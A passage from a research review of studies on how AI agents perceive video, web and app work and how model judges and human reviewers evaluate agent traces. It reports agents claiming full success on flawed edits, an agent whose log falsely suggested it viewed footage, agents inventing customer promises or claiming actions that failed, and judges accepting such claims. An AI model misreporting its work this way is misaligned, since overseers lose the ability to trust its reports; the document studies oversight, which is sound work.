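An agent that met every requirement in the brief could honestly report success and still fail the quality test. But this can't excuse all the success claims. Of the 738 delivered videos that failed some test, about 33 came without a claim of full success, and 101 failed a test of an explicit requirement in the brief. Even if all 33 were among those 101, at least about 68 reports claimed full success for a video that didn't meet an explicit requirement.

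Better instructions may not be enough to close the quality gap. The agent resolved 15 jobs with editing advice and 12 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The advice covered how to review an edit but didn't describe the quality test.

The agents' limited perception does not explain everything the editors disliked. Among the notes preferring the reference edit, 32% mentioned text and graphics and 20% mentioned colour, both of which are visible in stills. Sound design (23%), pacing (18%) and music (17%) are harder to judge without watching and listening. However, the agents could have partly measured pacing by counting their own cuts, and they changed shots only 0.72 times as often as the reference edits.

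### Judges that read stills too

Only one of the three models that judged quality, Gemini 3.8 Flash, watched the videos with sound. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 read contact sheets with one still per second, which at a common film speed is one frame in 24. They also received four measurements:

- cuts per minute
- the longest stretch of static picture
- overall loudness
- the share of the video that is silent

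They used this to score the story, pacing, picture, sound and graphics. They had no transcript, so they rated the sound from two numbers. They might have noticed the apron in the baker's clip, but probably not the engine, because it would have changed the overall loudness only slightly.

Gupta and colleagues corrected for the judges' leniency by requiring an agent's edit to beat the reference edit by a set margin. They put the three judges' scores on a common scale, averaged them, and chose margins so that agents would pass about as often as the human editors had preferred the agents' edits or seen no difference. Every margin was positive, so without them the panel would have passed more agent edits than the editors did. For short videos in the style of social media posts, the margin was 1.54 standard deviations, roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

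The judges may have been lenient because they missed faults that viewers noticed, or because their taste differed from the editors'. The study reports only the panel's combined score, so it can't show whether the judge that watched the videos agreed more closely with the editors than the two that viewed stills did.

With the margins in place, the quality test and the other tests together ranked the agents much as the editors did (correlation 0.93). The panel was much less reliable on single videos. Its agreement with the majority of editors was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Individual editors did no better, agreeing with the majority of the others at 0.14. The total of 562 quality failures is therefore informative about the agents as a group, but a single failure is weak evidence that a particular film was poor.

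### Adding better ways to look

Timeline-Bench does not compare the same agent with better and worse views of the footage. The closest such test for video editing is by Yu and colleagues, who built VIVID, a set of tools for existing coding agents. An agent using VIVID can request stills from any time range, enlarge part of the picture, examine a stretch of sound as a waveform or spectrogram, and transcribe it. VIVID stores these observations with the version of the file they came from and helps the agent review its render.

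They tested it on 100 jobs from Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticVBench*. The jobs are of four types:

- Assembly: choose the clip that matches each shot in a storyboard
- Repair: find and fix a defect
- Sequencing: put shuffled clips back in order
- Repurpose: turn a long video into a short one, such as a trailer

In the original tests by Cao and colleagues, the best agent scored about 31%, while human editors scored 81% to 95%, depending on the type of job. VIVID raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex from 38.4% to 58.6%. Yu and colleagues then removed one part of VIVID at a time.

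| Score (%) | All jobs | Assembly | Repair | Sequencing | Repurpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VIVID with all its parts | 58.6 | 77.1 | 43.0 | 57.9 | 57.7 |
| Without on-demand inspection | 42.6 | 46.8 | 36.0 | 39.9 | 46.0 |
| Without stored observations and notes | 47.8 | 59.9 | 22.9 | 47.4 | 54.4 |
| Without output review | 44.0 | 49.8 | 26.7 | 48.3 | 46.3 |
| Codex without VIVID | 38.4 | 48 | 39 | 33 | 34 |

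Assembly jobs give the clearest evidence that looking at the footage matters. Their clips are silent, and the wrong clips differ from the right one only in a property such as camera angle or movement. No agent used transcription in these jobs, and the score fell by 30 points when Yu and colleagues removed on-demand inspection.

Even so, the full version of VIVID also works from samples, since it returns stills, plots and transcripts. The experiment therefore doesn't compare watching with not watching. Yu and colleagues warn the agents in their prompt that "A transcript or spectrogram is not proof of listening." Plain Codex could already extract stills with FFmpeg, and VIVID made it easier to request the right ones and keep track of them.

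The Repair column is also odd, because all three reduced versions scored below Codex without VIVID, two of them far below. Losing the benefit of the removed part cannot explain this alone. The agent may have followed a workflow that no longer fitted its tools, or chance may have played a large role, since there are only 18 Repair jobs. The 16.0-point and 14.6-point losses from removing inspection and output review are better read as signs that both help than as measurements of how much.

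For each job, three hired editing experts compared one run with VIVID and one without. They found the right content in the edit in 57.0% of assessments with VIVID, up from 32.6% without it, and cuts in the right places in 69.0%, up from 43.0%. They also checked whether each video followed the agent's own plan. Without VIVID, it did in 81.1% of assessments, so a reviewer who approved the plan without watching the video would sometimes have approved edits the agent had not made. With VIVID, the figure was 96.2%.

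Repair scores improved little in any set-up, rising by 4 points in Codex, 6 in Claude Code and not at all in OpenCode. An earlier experiment by Cao and colleagues suggests that agents struggle with the repair itself, such as removing an echo or restoring a blurred picture, even when they know where the defect is. Telling agents its exact location raised the average Repair score by only 13 points.

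### Letting the model watch and listen

In *MMTB*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) more directly varied what agents could perceive. Their 105 jobs involve audio and video files and include work other than editing, such as choosing the best take of a performance or noting who said what in a meeting. They kept the model and the basic harness the same and changed which tools could pass images, sound or video straight to the model. Agents without one of these tools could still convert a file into text or measurements.

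| Tools for perceiving files | Jobs solved, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jobs solved, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.7% | 12.4% |
| Images | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| Audio | 10.5% | 25.7% |
| Video | 22.9% | 28.6% |
| Images and audio | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Images and video | 16.2% | 33.3% |
| Audio and video | 21.9% | 27.6% |
| All three | 17.1% | 32.4% |
| All three, but only those that suit the files | 22.9% | 37.1% |

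Still images alone didn't help either model, but direct access to sound or video more than doubled Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate. In a job that required choosing a musical take by its tone, the agent with an audio tool listened to each take, while the agent without perception tools read the brief and guessed a filename.

More tools weren't always better. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with images and video than with video alone, and both models did better when the harness hid tools that didn't suit the files. Heo and colleagues suggest that surplus tools led agents to gather redundant evidence. Each configuration ran only once per job, and a five-point gap is only about five jobs, but the jump from stills to sound or video is too large to dismiss as run-to-run variation.

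Part of the jump may reflect the time limit, since agents had ten minutes per job and conversion is slow. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged almost nine minutes without perception tools and a little over seven with the best set of tools. Heo and colleagues also screened out jobs that baseline agents solved easily, which may have removed some that could be done with text alone.

### When stills and transcripts are enough

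Codex, which had no audio or video tools, solved six of the MMTB jobs that the best configuration of Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, including transcribing a photographed page and correcting a constant delay between sound and picture. The two agents also used different models, but in these six jobs a program can extract the relevant information as text or numbers. The Gemini agent solved 28 jobs that Codex did not, many of which required matching a sound to something on screen.

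Cao and colleagues describe two similar successes. In one, an agent put nine shuffled clips in the correct order by combining stills, transcripts and on-screen subtitles. In the other, an agent repaired a Formula 1 broadcast in which someone had swapped two stretches. It first made a contact sheet with one still per second and saw nothing wrong. It then transcribed the commentary, enlarged the leaderboard in the stills, and found that the lap counter went out of sequence. The repaired video had the same number of frames as the source.

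A text-only planner can have an advantage. In the harness OpenClaw, a second model looks at the images, and the planning model never receives them. GPT-5.5 scored 18% on Assembly in OpenClaw, compared with 38% in Codex, but its Sequencing score in OpenClaw was the best of any combination of model and harness. Cao and colleagues think that working without the images let it concentrate on the story. The harnesses differ in other ways, so the missing images may not fully explain either result.

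Cao and colleagues' strangest case is a one-minute recap of *KNEAD*, a short comedy about a housewife and an alien possession. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the narration from the brief, generated a simple chord as music, cut four clips at fixed times and joined it all together, for about 20 cents. The model never received any frames of the film. They report that this was their highest-scoring run on a Repurpose job.

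The agent edited the film without seeing it, but the log could easily have misled an overseer. It contains commands that extract stills from the film, which look like an effort to watch it. In this harness, a still reaches the model only if the agent opens the file, and the agent only listed the folder. To catch this, a reviewer would have to know how the harness handles images and notice that the agent never ran a command to open the stills.

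### Reviewing the finished work

An agent that can't perceive everything in the source might still catch its mistakes by inspecting the result. Scores were lower without VIVID's output review, which supports this. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an agent condensing a speech by Greta Thunberg inspected its first render, corrected the captions, and then noticed that one of her phrases came up too often. It cut some of the repeats and used the time for a complete statement about climate risk. Plain Codex delivered a version with some distorted frames and missing captions.

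Being able to review their work doesn't guarantee that agents will get a good result, especially for sound. In *AVCodeEdit*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild a video from scratch in code while making requested changes. All the agents could inspect the source and review their renders. A model then checked whether each change was present. All 13 models tested scored highest on visual checks, lower on audio checks and lowest on checks that needed both. GPT-6 Astra scored 89.2%, 79.8% and 71.7%, respectively.

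The last drop may be less revealing than it looks. If a combined check requires both the picture and the sound to be right, and the two fail independently, GPT-6 Astra's expected score is about 71%. The task also differs from ordinary editing because the agents could not reuse any of the original footage or sound, so an agent may know exactly what a violin in the source sounds like but be unable to synthesise it.

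Chen and colleagues also found that a poor edit can score well on technical measurements. GPT-6 Luna had the highest scores of any model for smooth motion, stable appearance and visual appeal, but it preserved only 23.0% of the details it was supposed to leave unchanged, compared with 58.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

Studies of still images and interfaces have found smaller benefits from letting agents see their work. In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra drew pictures by writing code. Its drawings had the right structure 83.0% of the time when it never saw the canvas and 85.6% when it saw the canvas after each round. In *Coding with Eyes* (2026), agents that wrote programs with graphical interfaces resolved 24.8% of tasks with text-only debugging and 27.6% when they could see the interface while debugging. Adding a screenshot of each bug at the fixing stage raised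 this to 28.3%.

The gain in drawing was probably small partly because the agent wrote every shape itself, so its code describes the picture almost completely. A video editor's commands specify only which seconds to keep, not what is in them. The more fully a text proxy determines the rendered view, the less there is to gain from looking at it.

Animation falls somewhere between the two. *AnimWeb-Bench* (2026) includes a log of an agent that built an animated web page to match a video. When given only the video, or full-size stills from it, the agent submitted its page without viewing it. It had a way to correct the timing and motion only when it could record its page and compare the frames with the original.

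For slides, *SeaSlides* (2026) saves money by running the cheapest checks first. The agent starts by fixing errors that the slide-building software reports as text. Scripts then check for blank pages and overflowing content. The agent inspects the rendered slides only after those checks pass, looking for visual problems such as poor contrast.

How well an agent corrects its work also depends on the feedback it gets from an inspection. In an experiment from *LiveWorkspace* (2026), GPT-5.2 had one round to correct a web page so that it matched a target design. It fixed 11.8% of the discrepancies when given descriptions of the target and the current page, and 46.3% when also given a list of the differences between them. It introduced about 5 new faults per page with that list and nearly 15 with a screenshot as feedback. The list is also a text proxy, but it describes how the page looks and identifies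 the faults, which the agent has to find for itself in a screenshot.

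## Tests of automated judges given different views of the same run

Researchers can test what a judge misses because of its view by keeping the agent's run fixed and changing only what the judge reads. Any difference in the verdicts then comes from the judge. Knowing the right verdict is the hard part, because experts who label runs also make mistakes and may overlook the same things as the judge.

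### Faults planted in correct runs

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) plants known faults in correct runs. A script plays a customer-support agent that handles refund requests. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, either refunds the authorised amount or passes the case to a person, and then replies to the customer. The script always follows this procedure, so its runs are correct by construction. A second program changes one step and replays the run, so that the shop's system responds to the altered step as it really would. This produced 400 runs with exact labels, 100 of them clean and 50 with each of six faults.

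Four of the faults leave the reply to the customer unchanged:

- looking up the order a second time instead of reading the policy
- requesting the policy for an invented product
- issuing a refund without checking eligibility
- refunding an amount other than the authorised one

The other two change the reply. In one, the agent stops early and sends a holding message, and in the other, it adds an invented promise.

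The first judge, the small open model Qwen2.5 14B, read only the customer's request and the agent's reply. Its prompt included a note that not seeing the agent's steps was no evidence of a fault. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on which of the four hidden faults they had. These figures are its recall, since a positive verdict here means "faulty". Despite this recall, the judge can't be detecting the faults, because the text it reads is the same with and without them.

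Mohammadi makes this visible by comparing each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

```
paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged
                        − share of their clean originals flagged
```

In a clean run of a full-price refund, the agent confirms that the customer is eligible, refunds the money and sends a reply. In the faulty version, it skips the check but refunds the same amount and sends the same reply. The judge flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs of this kind. If the program removes the eligibility check from all 17, the judge receives the same requests and replies and flags the same 13. Its recall and false-alarm rate are both 13/17 (76%), so its paired discrimination is zero.

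Measured discrimination was zero for all four hidden faults. Recall varied among them because the judge flagged some kinds of case more often than others. It flagged most of the clean refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent had rightly passed on a request that was too late, for a non-refundable item or from the wrong customer. Faults that can only occur in a refund therefore had the highest recall. When Mohammadi later ran the same model on a newer version of its serving software, recall on the four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, again with no discrimination.

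Sorting the faults by seriousness doesn't solve the problem. The judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or an unresolved case and 45% of the rest, but these rates overstate how well it catches serious faults. After pairing, they fall to 39 and 5 percentage points, all of which come from the two faults that change the reply.

When the same model received every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 runs with hidden faults and none of the 100 clean runs. But 100 clean runs are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. If the true rate were 3.6% and one run in 20 were faulty, about 40% of the judge's warnings would be false.

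### What the judge sees and what it is asked

The two judges differed in both their instructions and their views, so Mohammadi tested all four combinations of instructions and view. The table gives paired discrimination in percentage points.

| What the judge read | What it was told to do | 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged | 100 faults that change the reply | Clean runs flagged, out of 141 |
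| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0 | 46 | 32 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | −1 | 49 | 22 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 69 | 60 | 0 |
| Every step | Check each step | 100 | 53 | 0 |

The instruction to check each step did not help a judge that couldn't see the steps. (The −1 reflects one pair in which the model gave different verdicts on identical text.) When the model could see the steps but was told to judge only the reply, it still flagged every refund that lacked a check or was for the wrong amount, but it flagged only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product's policy and 6 of the 50 redundant lookups. The judge needed to see the steps to detect any of the hidden faults, but the instruction made a difference only for the redundant lookups and the invented products.

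The judges showed a different weakness with invented promises, which appear in the reply, where every version of the judge could read them, but have no support in the steps. In the original test, the judge with the full run and the thorough instruction flagged only 9 of 50, though these should have been easy for it. It caught all eight that contained the same sentence about a voucher, but only one of the 42 with other wording. In one run, the agent's reply claimed that it had cancelled a subscription linked to the order, although no subscription appears in the run. The judge went through all six steps and concluded that the agent had followed the procedure correctly.

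These numbers come from a scripted agent at one imaginary support desk, and real agents fail less neatly. When Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 cases itself, a rule-based checker flagged 13 runs, all because the agent stopped too soon. The judge with every step and the thorough instruction flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written something that read like a resolution. The planted refund errors may also be too well hidden, because the script's reply still gives the right amount after a wrong refund. In all 20 of its refund replies, the real agent gave the amount it had actually refunded. The zero for hidden faults, however, applies to any judge that reads only the request and reply.

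### Real runs on the web

In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested judges on mistakes that agents made on their own. Four models produced 1,302 runs on five sets of web tasks, including WebArena and VisualWebArena. Six experts labelled each run for success, for unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and for pointless repetition. Here, a positive verdict means "successful".

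The best of the 12 model judges, GPT-4o given the final page's accessibility tree, had 69.8% precision, so about three in ten of the runs it approved had failed. These results date from April 2025 and don't cover later models.

Lù and colleagues also varied what one judge, GPT-4o mini, was shown. It always received the agent's actions and reasoning, plus a tree of the final page, a screenshot of it, both, or neither.

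| View of the final page | Success: precision | Success: recall | Side effects: precision | Side effects: recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree and screenshot | 62.1% | 81.7% | 6.5% | 31.9% |
| Tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 7.2% | 70.8% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 6.6% | 31.9% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 7.2% | 76.4% |

The judge with both the screenshot and the tree had 2.4 points lower precision than the judge with the screenshot alone. Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracted it. The gap is too small to be more than weak evidence for that, but nothing in the table indicates that adding the tree made approvals more reliable. The judge that never saw the page had only 4 points lower precision than the judge with the best view.

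The judge could do nearly as well without the page partly because it relied heavily on the agent's account. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that this was the requested item, and the judge agreed. In another run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Another reason is that all four versions covered only the last page, while an agent can do damage on any page it visits.

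That may help explain the results for side effects, where about 13 of every 14 warnings were false (a precision near 7%) whatever view the judge was given. Adding a screenshot cut the share of real side effects that the judge found from 76.4% to 31.9%.

Some errors had causes other than the view or misplaced trust. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge described this as a purchase.

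The programs that score these benchmarks automatically had higher precision than any model judge, 83.8%, but found only 55.9% of the successes. One program rejected a correct answer because it was a full sentence rather than just the name of a national park. The experts could also have marked a failed run as a success if it looked fine on screen, since they worked mainly from screenshots, actions and reasoning, and opened the trees or the site itself when the screenshots weren't enough.

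### Newer judges on phones

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 931 Android runs across 59 apps, which graduate students had labelled. The test combined six judging methods with five models, most of them newer than the ones Lù and colleagues used. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, ranged from 76% to 91%.

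The two studies' scores aren't directly comparable, because about 53% of the phone runs had succeeded, whereas most of the web runs had failed, and high precision is easier to reach when successes are common. Still, with Gemini 3 Flash, Lù and colleagues' judging method reached 89.3% accuracy on the phone runs, so better models have probably helped.

Wang and colleagues also designed a simple judge whose inputs they could vary one at a time. Its accuracy with three screenshots from each run was as follows.

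| Added to three screenshots | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| Interface trees | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| The agent's reasoning | 88.9% | 84.0% |
| Both | 90.1% | 84.3% |

As on the web, adding trees to screenshots helped judges very little. Showing them more of the run helped more. GPT-5-mini was right 83.8% of the time with only the last screenshot and 90.8% with up to 48. Three other models gained between 2 and 6 points. More screenshots helped only while they remained legible. Judges did worse with 192 tiny screenshots than with 48 larger ones that had the same total number of pixels.

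One of the six methods relies mainly on text. It lists the agent's actions and the interface elements at each step, and uses screenshots only for runs without such text. With GPT-5-mini it reached 88.2%, less than 3 points below the best method, but with Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 8 points behind the best. On one set of short tasks in text-heavy apps, it was the best method for three of the five models. A judge can therefore do about as well with a text proxy of the whole run as with screenshots, at least when much of what matters on the screen is text and the model handles the format well.

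These error rates also affect training. Wang and colleagues trained a small agent on the verdicts of their simple GPT-5-mini judge, and it completed 45.4% of a set of easy tasks. An otherwise identical agent completed 54.6% after training on the verdicts of programs that inspect the phone's state.

### Letting the judge look for itself

A judge that can query the environment isn't limited to the record of the run. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such judges in *AJ-Bench* on 516 runs covering web research, work with files and databases, and office tasks on a desktop. For the last two kinds, they rebuilt the final environment by replaying the agent's actions, then let the judge explore it with tools. They scored judges by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are.

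With tools, GPT-5-mini's average score rose from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The gains were largest on office tasks. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on slides, 24 on text documents and 18 on spreadsheets, compared with 7 on files and 2 on databases. This is probably because a list of clicks gives little idea of how a slide turned out, while a command that writes a file includes the file's text.

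A higher F1 score doesn't always mean that the judge caught more failures. With tools, GPT-5-mini wrongly rejected 29% of the successful slide runs, down from 67% without them, but it wrongly approved about the same share of failed runs (16% with tools and 14% without). On spreadsheets, wrongful approvals fell from 37% without tools to 9% with them. These percentages are rough because there were only 42 slide runs and 38 spreadsheet runs.

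Giving a judge access to the environment can't make up for every weakness in the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7 when it had tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5-mini with them. When DeepSeek-V3.2 erred on office tasks, it had usually called a suitable tool and misread the result. In one file task, an agent had to fix a bug in a program but changed the wrong line. The judge read the entire file, spent most of its effort on the agent's irrelevant change, and never examined the line with the bug.

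How the live desktop was shown to the judge had no consistent effect. Screenshots worked best for text documents, and trees and screenshots together worked best for spreadsheets. For slides, the tree alone did about as well as the two together.

*PRORE* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the judging between two models. A general model decides what to check, and an agent trained to operate phones opens the relevant app to check it. If the task was to take two photos, screenshots of the camera app may not show whether the phone saved them, so the second agent looks in the gallery. Over more than 3,000 phone runs, this system was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that only read the record of the run.

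Probing raised the cost of a verdict from 1–2 cents to about 6 cents. Dai and colleagues calculate that the more expensive judge pays for itself when a developer is collecting successful runs as training data and each run costs more than 78 cents, because it discards fewer good runs. Shi and colleagues also describe judging with tools as substantially more expensive, but give no figures.

The gain from probing depended on how the system planned its checks and compared the evidence. When Dai and colleagues used a simple fixed prompt to plan the checks, accuracy rose only from 88.8% to 89.5%. Wrongful approvals fell from 7.7% of all runs to 2.6%, but wrongful rejections rose from 3.4% to 7.9%. Better planning and a more structured comparison of the evidence brought accuracy to 93.1%. With GPT-4o in place of Gemini 2.5 Pro as the general model, the full system's accuracy was 85.0%, lower than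 that of the version without probing.

Even a well-planned check may fail to distinguish success from failure. When the instruction was to move a note from one folder to another, the system planned to check only that the note was in the new folder. The note would also be there if the agent had copied it instead of moving it. For a similar task with a photo, the system planned to check both folders.

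A checking agent can also alter the evidence. In their prompt for the final verdict, Dai and colleagues tell the model to discard anything the checking agent caused, such as an accidental save. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both found unsaved changes in agents' work. If a checker saved such a document while inspecting it, the failed run would look like a success. Shi and colleagues protected the original by replaying the run in a separate copy, but they had to exclude desktop tasks that didn't end in the same state each time. An email or a payment on a live site would be even harder to replay.

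### Judging from a written account of the screen

Another approach still gives the judge text but improves it. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, generate a "behaviour narrative". For each action, a model receives the action and screenshots from before and three seconds after it, then writes down what changed. The first screenshot marks where the agent is about to click, and the second comes with an enlarged view of the area around the pointer. If the agent clicks "Save" and nothing happens, the narrative should record that, even if the agent believes the click worked.

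A second model then reads the narratives of several runs at the same task, with the first and last screenshots of each, and picks the best run. On OSWorld, an agent using GPT-5 Mini completed 49.8% of tasks in a single run. Choosing among ten runs by their narratives raised this to 60.2%. Scoring each of the ten runs separately with an adapted version of WebJudge, an earlier judge, and picking the one with the highest score raised it only to 50.4%.

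The narrative judge also saw all ten candidates side by side, so this comparison changes two things at once. Picking the best of ten is easier than deciding whether one particular run succeeded, which is what an overseer usually needs to know. The narrative can include only what the two screenshots show, and some of these agents could also edit files by running code, which may change a document without changing the screen.

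Other results suggest that rewriting a run as text can help or harm a judge, depending on what the text is based on. Lù and colleagues tested an existing judge that reads summaries of how the accessibility tree changed from step to step. Its precision was 52.5%, the lowest of all the judges, while the same model, Llama 3.3, reached 67.7% when it used their own design and read the final tree. For another judge, replacing the final screenshot with a model-written caption barely changed overall precision (67.6% with the screenshot and 67.7% with the caption), but lowered it by 5 points on VisualWebArena, where tasks depend on images.

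Dai and colleagues also had a model condense the screens into short claims before the verdict. This halved wrongful rejections, from 6.9% to 3.4% of runs, but doubled wrongful approvals, from 1.7% to 3.4%. The test seems to have covered only 116 runs, so each change reflects only a few cases. Still, the result suggests that a cleaner account can make a judge more willing to approve runs, including ones it should reject.

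### Telling a limited view from a limited judge

Comparing a run with and without a planted fault can show whether a judge missed the fault because of its limited view or because it failed to use what it saw. If the fault doesn't change the judge's input, the view kept the judge from detecting it. If the input changes but the verdict doesn't, the judge had the evidence and failed to use it.

Mohammadi's second model, Llama 3.1 8B, is an extreme case of the latter. It received every step and flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its recall was 99%, but its verdicts didn't usefully distinguish faulty runs from sound ones. In most of the faulty runs it flagged, it also identified the right step, so the relevant information had reached it.

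Asking the same judge again does little to fix such failures. Mohammadi took the majority of three verdicts from Qwen2.5 14B, which tripled the time per run without a measurable gain. The majority vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases the judge didn't flag the run in any of its three verdicts. More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 with low reasoning effort, 76.0 with medium and 73.8 with high.

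Natural mistakes have no clean original to compare with, but researchers can give several models the same runs and look at how their errors differ. Wang and colleagues collected the runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini there were 48, including 30 successes that the judges rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B there were 78, including 71 failures that the judges approved. In many of these failures, the agent had finished only part of the task or ignored a condition such as "nearest". Both models used the same methods and views, so the view can't explain why GPT-5-mini was too strict and Qwen2.5-VL-72B too lenient.

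Wang and colleagues attribute only 7 of GPT-5-mini's 48 cases to changes that the screenshots did not show. That probably understates how often judges err because of what they are shown. The labellers also worked from screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning, so if a run failed without leaving a trace in any of these, they would label it a success, and a judge that approved it would count as correct.

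## Studies of people who supervise agents through traces

Like a model judge, a person who reviews an agent can miss an error because the view leaves out the evidence or because they fail to use it. People also get tired of long traces, check only what looks odd, or decide to trust the agent. A different view can supply missing evidence, and a better-organised one can help a reviewer who has too much to read, but neither will do much for someone who has already decided that the agent is right.

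*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers who use agents. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the developers described their oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb, not full review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* cautions that 12 of the 17 worked at one company and that the developers delegated fairly small tasks, which made the finished work easier to review. Reviews of longer runs are probably less complete.

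In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate different ways in which an agent can depart from what its user expected. The failures that users rated as more severe were also the ones they thought were harder to notice. These ratings are opinions, and it would take an experiment to find out what people actually notice.

### What people missed in a browser agent's trace

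*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three such studies, run at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent operates a web browser, runs code and works with files. One panel shows the trace as text: the plan, a description of each action, and a summary of each group of actions. A second panel shows the live browser and screenshots from earlier in the run, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. The participants therefore had a text proxy and much of the rendered view side by side.

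In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once:

- add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart
- save a list of all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site
- work out how much a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes if they visited four times

Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical faults, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 for the pizza task, 5 of 10 for the recipe task and 10 of 12 for the aquarium task. The person and the agent produced these results together, so they include some errors that the person noticed but could not fix.

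In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant trusted the log, although the browser on the same screen showed only two items in the cart. A reviewer with only the log could not have caught the error.

In most of the wrong attempts at the recipe task, by contrast, the agent never scrolled down to the appetiser recipes, although the section's heading was visible. Those recipes therefore couldn't appear in the trace. A reviewer could have wondered what was under the heading, but had to visit the site to find out.

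In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed, one because Magentic-UI prompted them about it and one because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

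Nine of the 12 participants complained that the text, plans or screenshots were wordy, repetitive or hard to follow. But the amount of material doesn't explain every lapse. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

### Three kinds of summary

If the trace is too long, an obvious remedy is to summarise it. In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, the results of finished runs and asked whether each answer was correct. They tested three designs:

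- Flowchart: the main actions as boxes joined by arrows
- Citation: a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that open screenshots
- Specification: a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, plus a list of assumptions the agent had made

For a question about the price of a Friday train ticket, for example, one requirement is that the agent searched for Friday trains. For a question about museum membership, an assumption might be that the family won't bring guests. Every design also made the full trace available.

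| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The ranking is only suggestive. Each design came with its own three questions, so the flowchart's may have been harder. The gap between 39% and 65% is six verdicts out of 23. People also spent about a third longer with the specification and consulted the full trace more often.

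Half of the participants defended a wrong answer at least once by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows the plan, which can be sensible even if the agent executes one step badly. Others accepted an answer because it came with supporting screenshots, sometimes without opening all of them.

Participants liked the original Magentic-UI trace least overall, but those who also ranked the designs for checking an answer put it first. They seem to have recognised that its detail was useful, even though they didn't enjoy reading it.

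### Faster reviews, but no more errors found

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues kept the full trace and added the checklist and the assumptions, linking each item to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four finished runs with this interface and four with the basic display. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

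The study reports its effects as Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two averages in units of the spread of individual results:

```
g = correction × (average with new interface − average with old) / standard deviation
```

The correction shrinks the result slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When participants correctly recognised a wrong answer, for example, they took 271 seconds on average with the basic display and 230 with the new one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by a standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67, and the correction brings it to −0.65. The minus sign means that participants were faster with the new display.

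| | Basic display | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval for g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all verdicts | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

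The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one did not help them find more errors. The whole gain in accuracy comes from two right answers that people rejected when they used the basic display. With the new interface, participants were also more confident about the 11 wrong answers they missed.

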